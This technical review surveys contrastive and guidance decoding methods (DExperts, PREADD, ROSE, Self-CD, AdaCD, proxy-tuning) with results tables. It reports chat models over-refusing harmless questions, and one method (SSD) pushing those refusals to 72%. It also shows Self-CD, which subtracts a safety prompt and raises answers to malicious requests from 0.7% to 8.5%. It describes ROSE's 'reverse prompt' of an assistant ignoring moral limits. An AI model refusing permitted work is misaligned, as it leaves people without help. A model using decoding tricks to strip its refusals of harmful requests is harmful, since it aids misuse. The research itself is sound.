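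Guidance helped most when earlier parts of the conversation distracted the model from its system prompt. The gain on precise instructions is also clear, but the gain on the 239 handwritten cases could be due to chance. Guidance made little difference in the last row, even with the better of two negative prompts. The paper's headline figures are slightly higher than those for γ = 1.5 because they use the best strength for each test.

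Further training raised every score by more than guidance did, and after that training, guidance at γ = 1.5 added at most about one point. Mu and colleagues suggest that guidance amplifies the model's existing mechanisms for obeying the system prompt. This would explain why it adds little after training has strengthened them.

A related experiment shows that a model may need little amplification. In *PromptCD*, Bi, Ge and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 2 7B Chat false statements and checked whether it used them in its answers. In one case, the prompt stated that France's official language is English, and the question asked for the official language of a Frenchman's country.

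| First word of the answer | Logit without the statement | Logit with the statement | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 19.27 | 17.58 | −1.69 |
| English | 12.21 | 17.06 | +4.85 |

The prompt almost closed the gap, but the logit for "French" was still 0.52 higher. Guidance adds α times the change to each logit, so any α above 0.08, or γ above 1.08, would put "English" first. As this example shows, guidance makes a model follow its prompt more closely even when the prompt is false. PromptCD applies this kind of amplification to a pair of opposite prompts, one that encourages the wanted behavior and one that discourages it. Bi and colleagues report gains in helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

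*SyRuP* (Kim, Kang and Kim, 2026) combines guidance with a trained score. It compares the model's logits under the real system prompt and a neutral one, then adds a score for how well each token obeys the system prompt. On a test of personalized instructions, this raised the average rating of Llama 3.1 8B from 3.91 to 4.32 out of 5, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. The gain comes from both components together, so it doesn't measure the effect of guidance alone.

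*DoubtLess* (2026) returns to the full DExperts formula to shorten a large model's reasoning. A second model serves as the expert when prompted for brief reasoning and as the anti-expert when prompted for verbose reasoning. As in DExperts, only tokens in the large model's nucleus are eligible. The method doesn't change the logit of the end-of-reasoning marker, so the contrast can't directly push the model to stop early.

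Despite these results, guidance is not widely used when running language models, according to *Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization* (2026), which applies it during reinforcement learning instead.

### PREADD

Sanchez and colleagues did not test detoxification. Pei and colleagues did so in the same year with PREADD, which compares a model's predictions with and without an added sentence at the start, called a prefix. They multiply the difference by a control strength, here called k:

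log P(without prefix) + k · (log P(with prefix) − log P(without prefix))

At k = 1 this is ordinary prompting, and at k = 2 it is guidance with γ = 2. A negative k steers the model away from the prefix. At k = −1 the formula becomes 2 log P − log P⁻, which is the anti-only rule with α = 1.

The toxicity experiments used k = −1 and a prefix introducing text that contains stereotypes, threats, sexual content or profanity. The table shows the results for OPT-6.7B on the 1,000 most toxic prompts at this and other strengths, expressed as α.

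| α | Average toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (unsteered) | 0.375 | 62.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.329 | 61.0 |
| 1 | 0.299 | 69.1 |
| 2 | 0.274 | 83.3 |
| 3 | 0.236 | 96.6 |
| 5 | 0.213 | 198.4 |

Raising α above 1 reduced toxicity further, but each reduction came with a large loss of fluency. Pei and colleagues sampled from the whole vocabulary, and they blame the worst text on nonsensical tokens that the method made too likely. They expect truncation to help.

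Steering at α = 1 had little effect on human ratings of fluency and relevance. Judges rated 56.5% of the steered continuations fluent and 60.0% relevant, compared with 61.5% and 55.5% of the unsteered ones, and neither difference was statistically significant. In an earlier trial, judges compared 100 pairs directly and preferred the unsteered text slightly more often for both fluency and relevance. Pei and colleagues dropped that design because it penalized steered text that was acceptable but slightly worse.

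The PREADD paper also compares PREADD with FUDGE, which guides the base model with a small trained classifier. On toxic prompts, FUDGE's outputs still had a toxicity score of 0.355. On randomly chosen prompts, FUDGE lowered toxicity from 0.152 to 0.128, about as well as PREADD, which lowered it to 0.134. PREADD's advantage on toxic prompts doesn't show that prompting works better than trained experts, because the comparison didn't include DExperts.

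A second version of PREADD replaces the fixed prefix with whichever of 1,000 toxic sentences is most similar to the prompt. On OPT-6.7B, this worked better than the fixed prefix for random prompts (0.122) but worse for toxic ones (0.326). On GPT-J, it was better for toxic prompts too (0.240 against 0.269), so the best negative prompt depends on the model as well as the input.

#### Gender bias

The gender test used sentences that mention an occupation and stop just before a pronoun. The negative prefix was "The following text exhibits gender stereotypes." Subtracting it moved the female pronoun's probability closer to 50% on average, but the results for individual occupations suggest that this happened for a different reason than the intended one.

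| Occupation | Female pronoun, unsteered | Female pronoun, PREADD |
|---|---|---|
| Farmer | 20.5% | 43.5% |
| Mechanic | 27.6% | 51.4% |
| Salesperson | 47.6% | 68.1% |
| Supervisor | 55.9% | 68.2% |
| Hairdresser | 69.9% | 75.0% |
| Nurse | 80.5% | 80.8% |

Female pronouns became more likely for 33 of the 40 occupations. The average improved because the unsteered model favored male pronouns for 30 of them. Eight of the ten occupations for which it already favored female pronouns moved further from 50%. The model seems to have responded to the prefix mainly by writing more male pronouns, so the negative prompt mainly subtracted that tendency, which isn't quite what its wording suggests.

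#### Sentiment

For sentiment, PREADD steers towards a prefix instead of away from one. The prompts were the first 32 tokens of film reviews, and the goal was to continue each with the opposite sentiment. With k = 2, the success rates were much higher than with the same prefix used as an ordinary prompt:

| Method | Positive to negative | Negative to positive |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B, unsteered | 16.8% | 14.1% |
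| Ordinary prompt | 30.7% | 36.5% |
| FUDGE | 53.2% | 55.1% |
| PREADD, k = 2 | 63.1% | 62.4% |

PREADD steered about equally well in both directions, whereas DExperts was much better at steering toward negative sentiment. PREADD also avoids the weakness of DExperts' anti-only variant on this task, because it amplifies a description of the wanted sentiment instead of relying on moving away from the opposite one. The percentages for the two methods aren't comparable because the prompts and base models differed.

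Pei and colleagues' tests of different strengths leave the size of the gain uncertain. At k = 1, PREADD should be identical to ordinary prompting, yet it succeeded in 41.2% of the positive-to-negative cases, compared with 30.7% for the ordinary prompt. With 1,000 prompts, chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Amplification added 22 percentage points over the first figure, or 32 over the second. Increasing the strength further, to k = 3, lowered success to 46.6%.

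### Reverse prompts for safety

Chat models usually have a system prompt that asks them to be safe. ROSE, from Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *ROSE Doesn't Do That*, runs the model a second time with a reverse prompt, which describes a dishonest assistant that must answer every question and ignore moral and legal limits. With z⁺ for the logits under the safe prompt and z⁻ for those under the reverse prompt, it picks the token with the highest value of

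z⁺ − a · z⁻

ROSE's formula lacks the factor 1 + α, but multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't change which token scores highest. ROSE therefore picks the same tokens as the anti-only rule with α = a/(1 − a). For written answers, ROSE uses a = 0.5, which corresponds to α = 1.

This conversion stops working at a = 1, which helps explain why Zhong and colleagues found that performance dropped at a = 1.1. At a = 1.1 the two weights have a negative sum, so if a token has the same probability under both prompts, its score rises as that probability falls. A nonsensical token can then score higher than a sensible one, and ROSE has no truncation to prevent this.

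The table shows the percentage of answers to harmful questions that ChatGPT judged safe. Alpaca is a Llama model trained to follow instructions.

| Test | Model | Safe prompt | Reverse prompt | ROSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DangerousQA | Alpaca-7B | 69.0 | 24.0 | 76.5 |
| DangerousQA | Alpaca-13B | 71.5 | 18.0 | 85.0 |
| HarmfulQA | Alpaca-7B | 66.7 | 36.8 | 75.5 |
| HarmfulQA | Alpaca-13B | 60.3 | 26.4 | 74.3 |
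| XSTest, unsafe questions | Alpaca-7B | 76.5 | 63.0 | 88.0 |
| XSTest, unsafe questions | Alpaca-13B | 74.5 | 47.0 | 85.5 |

ROSE improved safety by 7.5 to 14 percentage points. Zhong and colleagues also tried several reverse prompts, and the ones that made the model less safe on their own tended to produce larger gains when subtracted. This is expected if guidance depends on how the model responds to the negative prompt.

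But a reverse prompt doesn't have to describe bad behavior to help. On CValues, a multiple-choice test of responsible answers in Chinese, ROSE raised Alpaca-7B's accuracy from 68.8% to 72.5%. Replacing the reverse prompt with nonsense about a "polka-dotted, acrobatic, and pineapple-scented juggler" still gave 71.7%. Morabito and colleagues got a similar result with random letters, but the explanation here is simple. Only one of the two runs includes the safe prompt, so subtracting almost any other prompt exaggerates the safe prompt's effect. On SafetyBench, a larger multiple-choice test, the reverse prompt raised accuracy by only about one point, and the nonsense prompt didn't raise it at all.

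Models with more safety training gained less in some cases. On CValues, Qwen-chat-7B improved only from 89.2% to 89.3%, but Llama 2 Chat 7B rose from 75.8% to 79.6%. All the models in the study date from 2023 or early 2024 and have at most 20 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to current models.

A model could also score well on these tests by refusing everything. ROSE doesn't make Alpaca-7B do that, since the model's score for answering ordinary requests increased from 37.3% to 43.2%. Questions that only sound dangerous are a harder test of whether a model refuses too much. XSTest includes 250 written for this purpose, but Zhong and colleagues report results only for its 200 unsafe questions.

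## When the anti-expert suppresses harmless text

An anti-expert gives a high probability to everything that is common in its training text, harmful or not. Subtracting it can therefore suppress the names of minority groups, a dialect or a whole topic along with the abuse. Researchers have measured this side effect in several methods related to DExperts, but there is little evidence on DExperts itself. The fixes tested so far address different causes, and they help least when a harmless word is in fact more common in toxic text.

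### Where the damage comes from

The DExperts formula adjusts a word's weight for any difference between the expert and the anti-expert, however small, even if it is noise. With α = 2, a word that is 20% more common in the harmless comments by chance has its weight raised by 44%.

An expert trained on comments from the same source cancels only the patterns that toxic and harmless comments share. The remaining differences include more than abuse. Many toxic comments are about minorities, so an anti-expert also learns to write about minorities. The table shows an invented example, the next word after "He told his parents that he was", with α = 2.

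| | gay | engaged | moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, P | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Expert, P⁺ | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Anti-expert, P⁻ | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Multiplier, (P⁺/P⁻)² | 0.028 | 5.06 | 5.06 |
| P times multiplier | 0.008 | 1.52 | 2.03 |
| DExperts, after rescaling | 0.002 | 0.43 | 0.57 |

"Gay" falls from 30% to about 0.2%, although nothing in the sentence is hostile. The two small models' probabilities don't justify such a drop. Liu and colleagues' data had about nine harmless comments for every toxic one. If the same ratio holds for comments that begin this way, the odds that the text is harmless start at 9 to 1. "Gay" is six times as likely under the anti-expert, which moves the odds to 9 to 6, so the text is still more likely to be harmless than toxic. Using Bayes' rule to weight each word by the probability that the text is harmless would leave "gay" at 21%. The DExperts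 formula doesn't account for the rarity of toxic comments, and at α = 2 it squares the sixfold ratio.

Another cause is that all three models condition only on the text so far. After "gay", the story might continue with a hug or an insult, and DExperts has to set the penalty before either appears. If one in twenty of the base model's continuations after "gay" became abusive, discarding just those texts would lower the word's share from 30% to 29%. Quotations raise the same difficulty, because a sentence that quotes a slur to condemn it can be identical, up to the slur, to one that uses it sincerely. Samplers that estimate how a text will end, such as those with twist functions, address this cause directly but need more training or computation.

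Subtraction also promotes words unrelated to harm. In the example, "engaged" rises from 30% to 43% only because toxic comments rarely mention engagements. This effect should be largest in the anti-only variant, which lacks a matching expert, and may partly explain why that variant's text was less fluent and less varied.

### Group names and dialect

The most direct evidence comes from Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*. They applied DAPT, PPLM, GeDi and a simple filter to the medium-sized GPT-2. The filter generates ten continuations and keeps the least toxic. Their training data came from the same Jigsaw competition as the comments used to train the DExperts models.

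They then measured how well the steered models predicted existing non-toxic tweets. One set contained the same messages in African American English and in what the researchers call White-Aligned English. Another contained 1,000 tweets with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". With PPLM, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 on the White-Aligned tweets and 4.3 on the tweets that mentioned a minority.

Unsteered GPT-2's perplexity was already about three times as high on African American English as on the White-Aligned versions, and the ratio rose to almost 400 as Xu and colleagues increased GeDi's steering strength. For their main comparison, they had to run GeDi at a strength of 0.3 because the recommended 30 made perplexity nearly infinite.

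Perplexity on fixed text is a severe test because a few words with almost no probability can dominate the result, but a human evaluation supports the same conclusion. Crowdworkers compared steered and unsteered continuations of 50 tweet openings in each dialect. Every steered model drifted from the topic more when the opening was in African American English, and workers preferred GeDi's text for relevance only half as often on these openings as on the White-Aligned ones. One GeDi continuation read "Mine uh unlimited number of vistors u".

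Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the labels. Annotators who don't know African American English often mistake it for abuse, and many abusive comments are aimed at minorities. Both cause the name or dialect of a minority group to correlate with toxicity labels, and a model trained on such data will learn this correlation regardless of how the decoding method uses the model.

They did not test DExperts. It probably has the same fault, because its expert and anti-expert were trained on the same labels. The effect could be larger than in GeDi because the ratio in the DExperts formula has no upper limit, or smaller because of nucleus truncation and a different strength. Liu and colleagues don't break down the results of their main experiments by group or dialect, but they warn that relying on biased toxicity classifiers could work against fairness. Their safeguard was the human evaluation,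 but it used a random sample of prompts, so it was not designed to detect harm to a particular group.

Suppressing harmless text can even improve a model's score on the usual toxicity measures, because Perspective overestimates the toxicity of harmless passages on some subjects. In an example from Schick and colleagues, self-debiased GPT-2 XL explains how to put a semen sample into a glass tube for a detection tool. Perspective gave this passage a 79% probability of being toxic, so a model that changed the subject would have scored better.

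Better training data would address this cause most directly. If the expert in the example had seen more harmless comments about gay people and gave "gay" 0.40 instead of 0.10, with 0.30 for each of the other words, DExperts would leave the word at 8% instead of 0.2%. If the expert matched the anti-expert's distribution, the word would stay at 30%. Xu and colleagues recommend better annotation, though they note that it costs more and that existing techniques for learning from biased labels are far from perfect.

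### Contrastive decoding and the plausibility constraint

Contrastive decoding deals with a different cause, the promotion of nonsense. Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, wanted long passages that neither repeat themselves nor wander off the topic. Small language models make these mistakes more often than large ones, so the method subtracts a small model's log-probabilities from a large model's:

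log P(large) − log P(small)

The small model needs no toxic training text, because the method is meant to remove its ordinary weaknesses. In one example, the large model alone keeps repeating "Hawaii" and "Honolulu", while the contrast favors the correct continuation, "1961", to which the large model assigns a probability of only 10%.

The difference alone is a poor way to choose tokens. In the same context, the large model gives the meaningless token "NetMessage" a probability of 3 in a billion, and the small model gives it 8 in a hundred trillion. The ratio is nearly 40,000, the highest in the vocabulary. The difference also undervalues easy words. GPT-2 splits "unicorn" into "unic" and "orn", and after "unic" both models give "orn" a probability of about 99%. The difference is then almost zero, so many bad continuations score higher.

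Li and colleagues therefore allow only tokens with at least a tenth of the top token's probability under the large model. "NetMessage" falls far below that threshold. After "unic", no other token can reach the required 9.9%, so "orn" is the only choice.

Removing the constraint ruined the text. On Wikipedia prompts with GPT-2 XL as the large model, perplexity rose from 17.77 to about 200,000, and MAUVE, a measure of how closely generated text resembles human text overall, fell from 0.92 to 0.01. Together, changes this large clearly show that the text got worse, although small differences in MAUVE may not mean much. *An Empirical Study On Contrastive Search And Contrastive Decoding* (Su and Xu, 2022) found that human judges preferred a rival method with a lower MAUVE score in 65% to 68.5% of pairs.

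DExperts needs this protection less because its formula keeps the base model's logits. A token with 99% probability under the base model stays near 99% when the expert and anti-expert agree about it. Nucleus truncation also removes tokens like "NetMessage". The constraint is more useful for methods that sample from the full vocabulary, as PREADD did in its original tests.

The constraint doesn't protect group names. In the example with "gay", the most likely word has a probability of 40%, so the threshold is a tenth of that, 4%, and all three words pass. The constraint depends only on the base model's predictions, not on whether the anti-expert penalizes a plausible word for a good reason.

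Two further results show that the choice of anti-expert matters as much as the filter. Replacing the small neural model with a trigram model lowered MAUVE to 0.73. Li and colleagues explain that a trigram model makes many mistakes that the large model doesn't share, so subtracting it corrects little. For summarization, subtracting a small summarizer gave worse summaries than ordinary beam search, because the small model's most likely summaries were already good and subtracting it removed correct choices.

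### The union operator

Dekoninck and colleagues designed a rule that changes a token's weight only when the toxic model prefers that token. It rests on their theorem about combining models, which lets the weights differ from token to token. The union of two models, Q₁ and Q₂, gives all the weight at each token to whichever model assigns it the higher probability. The theorem then gives

softmax(max(log Q₁, log Q₂))

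so a token is likely under the union if it is likely under either model.

To reduce toxicity, they subtract λ times the union of the base model and the toxic model from the base model. The weights at every token then sum to 1 − λ, and the theorem divides by this sum:

(log P − λ max(log P, log P⁻)) / (1 − λ)

If the base model gives a token at least as much probability as the toxic model does, the maximum is log P. The numerator is then (1 − λ) log P, and dividing by 1 − λ leaves the token with its original weight, P. If the toxic model gives the token more probability, the token's weight is P multiplied by (P/P⁻)^α, where α = λ/(1 − λ). This is the same penalty as in the anti-only rule, but without the corresponding boost for other tokens.

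The next table applies both rules to the earlier example at the same strength, α = 2.

| | gay | engaged | moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Anti-only rule | 3% | 29% | 68% |
| Union operator | 10% | 39% | 52% |

The anti-only rule makes "moving" more than twice as likely as "engaged", a change unrelated to toxicity. The union operator keeps their original ratio of 4 to 3.

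Because the untouched tokens stay in place, Dekoninck and colleagues could steer much more strongly. In their test on replies to 4chan messages, they ran PREADD at λ = 0.6 (equivalent to α = 1.5) and the union at λ = 0.96 and 0.99 (equivalent to α = 24 and 99).

| Method | Llama-2-13b toxicity | Perplexity | Pythia-12b toxicity | Perplexity | MPT-7b toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
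| Unsteered | 0.288 | 13.46 | 0.264 | 22.90 | 0.269 | 19.77 |
| PREADD | 0.208 | 12.73 | 0.183 | 32.38 | 0.190 | 23.07 |
| Union, λ = 0.96 | 0.201 | 11.08 | 0.170 | 22.87 | 0.193 | 19.67 |
| Union, λ = 0.99 | 0.186 | 12.05 | 0.171 | 26.16 | 0.188 | 24.15 |
| Union, λ = 0.96, plus classifier | 0.172 | 11.40 | 0.148 | 23.93 | 0.174 | 20.33 |

At λ = 0.96, the union improves on PREADD mainly in fluency. Its toxicity is close to PREADD's on all three models, but its perplexity on Pythia and MPT stays at the unsteered level, while PREADD raises it by 41% and 17%. On Llama, the union's perplexity is lower than the unsteered model's. The unsteered model computed these perplexities and assigns low perplexity to predictable text, so the lower value doesn't mean the union's text is better.

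With GPT-4 judging replies on toxicity and relevance, the union beat PREADD by 41% to 33% on Pythia and 41% to 32% on MPT, with the rest tied. On Llama the two were nearly even, at 40% to 38%.

At a strength as high as α = 24, a token that is only 10% more likely under the toxic prompt keeps about a tenth of its weight, so the rule nearly bans every token the toxic prompt makes more likely. "Gay" in the example would practically disappear. The operator protects words that the toxic model doesn't make more likely, but a harmless word that it does make more likely can lose more weight than under a milder rule. One-sided penalties can also affect ordinary text. When Schick and colleagues applied self-debiasing to RoBERTa at λ = 50, its perplexity on Wikipedia rose from 8.6 to an average of 9.7. At λ = 10, it rose only to 8.8.

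### Soft contrastive decoding

Shao and colleagues also restrict the penalty to tokens that a toxic model prefers, but they let its strength vary from step to step. They use their method, soft contrastive decoding, to rewrite toxic training text, so that other models can learn from the cleaned version. The base model is a Qwen2.5 model with a prompt that asks for a harmless rewrite, and the toxic model is a smaller Qwen2.5 fine-tuned on hate speech. For each token of the rewrite, the method works as follows:

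1. It measures the distance δ between the two models' next-token distributions.
2. It converts this distance into a strength between 0 and 1, α = ln(1 + δ) / (1 + ln(1 + δ)).
3. It multiplies α by the size of the vocabulary to get a number k, with a minimum of 10 and a maximum of half the vocabulary.
4. It finds the k tokens whose log-probability is most elevated under the toxic model.
5. It lowers the base model's logit for each of them by α times the absolute value of the toxic model's logit.

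Where the two models disagree, the method penalizes more tokens and penalizes each one more. When they agree, α is close to zero and little changes. This should leave much of a sentence alone, because most words in a rewrite are equally likely under both models.

The selection is broad even when the distance is small. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, a distance of 0.1 gives α = 0.087 and k of about 13,000. The penalty in the last step is also hard to justify, because adding 10 to all of the toxic model's logits would change the penalties without changing the model's predictions. A penalty based on the difference between the two models' log-probabilities would avoid this.

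Shao and colleagues tested the components separately by training GPT-2 XL on the rewritten text and measuring its toxicity probability on ToxiGen. For the types of hate speech covered by the training data, the probability fell from 0.54 to 0.48 when the rewriting model had only the prompt, and to 0.26 when it also used soft contrastive decoding. Adding the decoding method caused no measurable loss of meaning, since the rewrites' average similarity to the originals was 0.845 with the prompt alone and 0.847 with both. GPT-2 XL's perplexity and diversity also hardly differed.

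It is less clear whether the soft version improves on ordinary contrastive decoding. For the ordinary version, Shao and colleagues use the anti-only rule with a plausibility constraint, a formula they credit to O'Brien and Lewis (2023). The table shows the toxicity probability of three models trained on the rewrites. Each range covers five ways of measuring the distance δ.

| Model and type of hate speech | Prompt only | Ordinary contrastive decoding | Soft version |
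|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B, covered | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.16–0.20 |
| LLaMA2-7B, not covered | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.18–0.22 |
| OPT-6.7B, covered | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.16–0.19 |
| OPT-6.7B, not covered | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.18–0.23 |
| Falcon-7B, covered | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.13–0.19 |
| Falcon-7B, not covered | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.12–0.22 |

Shao and colleagues conclude that ordinary contrastive decoding is inferior to the soft variants. That holds for Falcon and mostly for OPT, but on LLaMA2 the ordinary version gave lower toxicity and lower perplexity than every soft variant. Results also depended on model size. Subtracting a 0.5-billion-parameter toxic model clearly helped a 3-billion-parameter base model, did almost nothing for a 7-billion-parameter one, and made the text worse when the base model also had 0.5 billion parameters.

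The rewrites keep some mentions of groups, such as Christians, Sikhs and Jews in one published example and a Black man entering a bookshop in another. The second example also keeps its prejudice, since the narrator feels uneasy when the man comes in. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that stronger steering can make text more conservative and remove sarcasm or emotional intensity. They relied mainly on automatic measures of quality, which would miss much of that loss.

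### Chat models that refuse harmless questions

Training can cause a similar fault, called over-refusal, without any anti-expert. Chat models learn to refuse dangerous requests, and many also refuse harmless ones that contain the same words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?". In *Navigating the OverKill in Large Language Models*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) replaced one word in ordinary trivia questions with a placeholder named after a harmful word, such as "unethical", and told the model what the placeholder stood for. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat refused none of the original questions and all of the altered ones. GPT-4 refused 10% of the altered ones.

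When Shi and colleagues asked models to classify questions as safe or unsafe, a word like "kill" had about as much influence on the answer in a harmless question as in a dangerous one. A system prompt that stressed safety increased its influence. They used this effect to build a remedy, Self-CD, which runs the model once with the safety prompt and once without it. If z_s stands for the logits with the prompt and z for those without, the new logits are

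z_s − α(z_s − z)

At α = 1, the safety prompt cancels out and only z remains. At the recommended value, α = 2.5, the result is 2.5z − 1.5z_s, which is the anti-only rule at a strength of 1.5 with the safety-prompted model as the anti-expert. Self-CD does the reverse of ROSE because it subtracts the output under a cautious prompt to make the model more willing to answer.

Suppose "Sorry" and "Sure" are the only possible first words. With the safety prompt, their logits are 3 and 1, so "Sorry" has a probability of 88%. Without it, the logits are 2 and 1.5, and the probability is 62%. Self-CD changes the logits to 0.5 and 2.25, which lowers the probability of "Sorry" to 15%.

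The table shows how often four of the models refused the harmless questions in XSTest.

| Model | With safety prompt | Without prompt | Self-CD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 54.4% | 38.0% | 10.0% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 59.6% | 39.6% | 9.6% |
| Vicuna 7B | 18.8% | 4.0% | 2.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 44.8% | 4.4% | 0.0% |

Across the eight models, the average refusal rate fell from 37.2% to 4.8%. About half of that reduction came from dropping the safety prompt, as did nearly all of the reduction for Mistral. The rest is probably somewhat overstated, because Shi and colleagues compared values of the strength α on the same questions they used to report the results. The smallest Llama 2 refused 19.2% of questions at α = 2, 10.0% at 2.5 and 17.2% at 3, so the low rate at 2.5 may partly reflect luck.

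Shi and colleagues also report that Self-CD had almost no effect on safety. A later test on newer models contradicts this. In *Please refuse to answer me!*, Qi, Lyu and colleagues (2026) compared Self-CD with their own method, AdaCD, by measuring refusals on three sets of harmless questions and three sets of malicious ones.

| Model | Harmless, default | Harmless, Self-CD | Harmless, AdaCD | Malicious, default | Malicious, Self-CD | Malicious, AdaCD |
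|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 32.6% | 19.9% | 16.6% | 99.3% | 91.5% | 99.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 41.2% | 36.5% | 33.0% | 99.7% | 94.5% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 14.8% | 8.7% | 7.9% | 99.4% | 93.4% | 99.7% |

With Self-CD, Llama 3 failed to refuse 8.5% of malicious requests, up from 0.7%. Self-CD weakens refusals even when a request is malicious, just as a toxicity anti-expert penalizes a group's name even when the sentence isn't abusive.

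Steering towards refusal can do more damage. SSD, which combines a chat model with a trained safety expert, raised Llama 3's refusals of harmless questions from 32.6% to 72.0%. Refusals of malicious questions, which had little room to rise, went from 99.3% to 99.9%. On Gemma 2 and Qwen3, SSD changed refusal rates little.

AdaCD, by Qi and colleagues, decides at each of the first few tokens whether to strengthen or weaken refusal. It runs the model once without a system prompt and once with the prompt "Please refuse to answer me!", and treats the difference between the two sets of logits as a representation of refusal. It adds this difference to strengthen refusal if the most likely token is the same with and without the prompt and the unprompted model's top probability is at least 90% of the prompted model's. Otherwise, it subtracts the difference to weaken refusal.

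Malicious requests usually meet both conditions, since the model refuses them firmly even without a prompt telling it to. The model may also start to refuse a harmless question, but it tends to be less certain. If the prompt makes the first word of a refusal 95% likely, AdaCD strengthens the refusal only when the unprompted model gives its own most likely word a probability of at least 85.5%. This would explain why AdaCD reduced refusals of harmless questions without a comparable loss of safety. A model that confidently refuses a harmless question would also meet this threshold, which may be why Gemma 2 still refused a third of the harmless questions.

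Truncation, which keeps nonsense out of steered text, can also prevent this kind of repair. When Qwen3 8B refused a harmless question about killing someone in the video game Call of Duty, the most likely first words were "I" at 60.8%, "As" at 20.7% and "It" at 16.1%. "Sure", the most direct way to begin an answer, had only 0.41%. A 90% nucleus contains just the first three, so DExperts could not have produced "Sure" at any steering strength.

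## Proxy-tuning and other later uses of the difference

The anti-expert in DExperts is a model of unwanted text. In many later uses of the formula, the subtracted model is instead a neutral reference point, so the difference between the two small models captures what a particular round of training changed. Adding this difference to a large model can make it behave much as if it had received the same training. Researchers have used this to turn large pretrained models into chatbots and to suppress knowledge that a model should not use. A related method uses the difference between two models to generate training text that makes other models less toxic.

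### A small chat model steers a large one

Developers usually build a chatbot in two stages. They pretrain a model to predict the next token in a vast amount of text, then fine-tune it on instructions, good answers and human preferences. The second stage is expensive for the largest models, and outsiders can't do it at all if the weights are private. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, fine-tune only a small model instead. Alisa Liu is the first author of both this paper and the DExperts paper, and the new method, proxy-tuning, is the DExperts formula with α = 1:

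softmax(z + z⁺ − z⁻)

The base model is a large pretrained model, the expert is a small fine-tuned one, and the anti-expert is the same small model before fine-tuning. There are two ways to group the terms:

- z + (z⁺ − z⁻) takes the change that fine-tuning made to the small model and applies it to the large one.
- z⁺ + (z − z⁻) starts with the small fine-tuned model and adds the advantage of a large pretrained model over a small one. Contrastive decoding uses the same difference between large and small.

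Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues use the same formula in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (2023). They illustrate it with the question of where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The table adapts their example with invented numbers.

| | Paris (correct) | Beijing | 1955 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large pretrained model | 40% | 5% | 55% |
| Small chat model (expert) | 45% | 50% | 5% |
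| Small pretrained model (anti-expert) | 22.5% | 25% | 52.5% |
| Expert / anti-expert | 2 | 2 | 0.10 |
| Large pretrained / small pretrained | 1.8 | 0.2 | 1.05 |
| Proxy-tuned model | 84% | 10.5% | 5.5% |

The large pretrained model strongly favors the right city over the wrong one, but its most likely continuation is a year, which doesn't answer the question. The small chat model answers with a place but slightly favors the wrong city. Dividing the probabilities of the small chat model (the expert) by those of the small pretrained model (the anti-expert) isolates the effect of fine-tuning, which doubles the probability of both cities and lowers that of the year. Dividing the large pretrained model's probabilities by the small pretrained model's isolates the large model's better knowledge, which mainly changes the probability of Paris relative to Beijing. Multiplying the large pretrained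 model's probabilities by the first ratio gives the same final probabilities as multiplying the small chat model's by the second, once both are normalized.

Grouping the terms as z + (z⁺ − z⁻) suggests that proxy-tuning should imitate a fine-tuned large model well if fine-tuning changes large and small models in similar ways. Grouping them as z⁺ + (z − z⁻) suggests that it should beat the small fine-tuned model only if more pretraining helps with the task.

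A robotics experiment shows why the reference model should match the expert. *Proxy Policy Steering* (2026) steers a large robot-control model with the difference between two small models, one trained on the task and one trained to imitate the large model. The robots succeeded 64% of the time. Without the small reference model, the success rate fell to 55%, because the difference then included errors typical of the small model as well as the effect of learning the task.

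### Results on Llama 2

Meta released pretrained and chat versions of Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues used the two 7-billion-parameter versions to steer the larger pretrained models, then compared the results with Meta's chat versions of those larger models.

The evaluation used five tests. AlpacaFarm contains 805 open-ended instructions, and GPT-4 judges whether the model's answer is better than one from an older OpenAI model. GSM consists of grade-school math problems. Each ToxiGen prompt lists hateful statements about a group, and the model should refuse to add another. TruthfulQA has 817 questions, many of them misleading. It provides two of the tests, one with free-form answers, which should be both true and informative, and one with multiple choice. All figures are percentages.

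| Model | AlpacaFarm wins | GSM correct | ToxiGen toxic | TruthfulQA, free answers | TruthfulQA, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B chat (expert) | 82.5 | 23.0 | 0.0 | 81.3 | 55.9 |
| 13B pretrained | 2.1 | 6.6 | 70.4 | 49.1 | 38.6 |
| 13B proxy-tuned | 83.4 | 26.4 | 0.1 | 82.0 | 57.4 |
| 13B chat | 87.3 | 32.4 | 0.0 | 80.4 | 61.6 |
| 70B pretrained | 3.7 | 9.6 | 67.4 | 53.9 | 42.3 |
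| 70B proxy-tuned | 88.0 | 32.0 | 0.0 | 85.1 | 59.2 |
| 70B chat | 90.4 | 51.8 | 0.0 | 79.6 | 68.3 |

Proxy-tuning cut toxic continuations from 70.4% to 0.1% at 13 billion parameters and from 67.4% to zero at 70 billion. The proxy-tuned models achieved this differently from a detoxified GPT-2, which continues the prompt with milder text. In one published example, the 13-billion-parameter model stopped continuing a list and replied that it could not "agree with or promote such harmful and discriminatory beliefs". The small chat model used as the expert also scored zero, so the test shows that its refusals carry over to a larger model, but not that the combination is safer than the expert alone.

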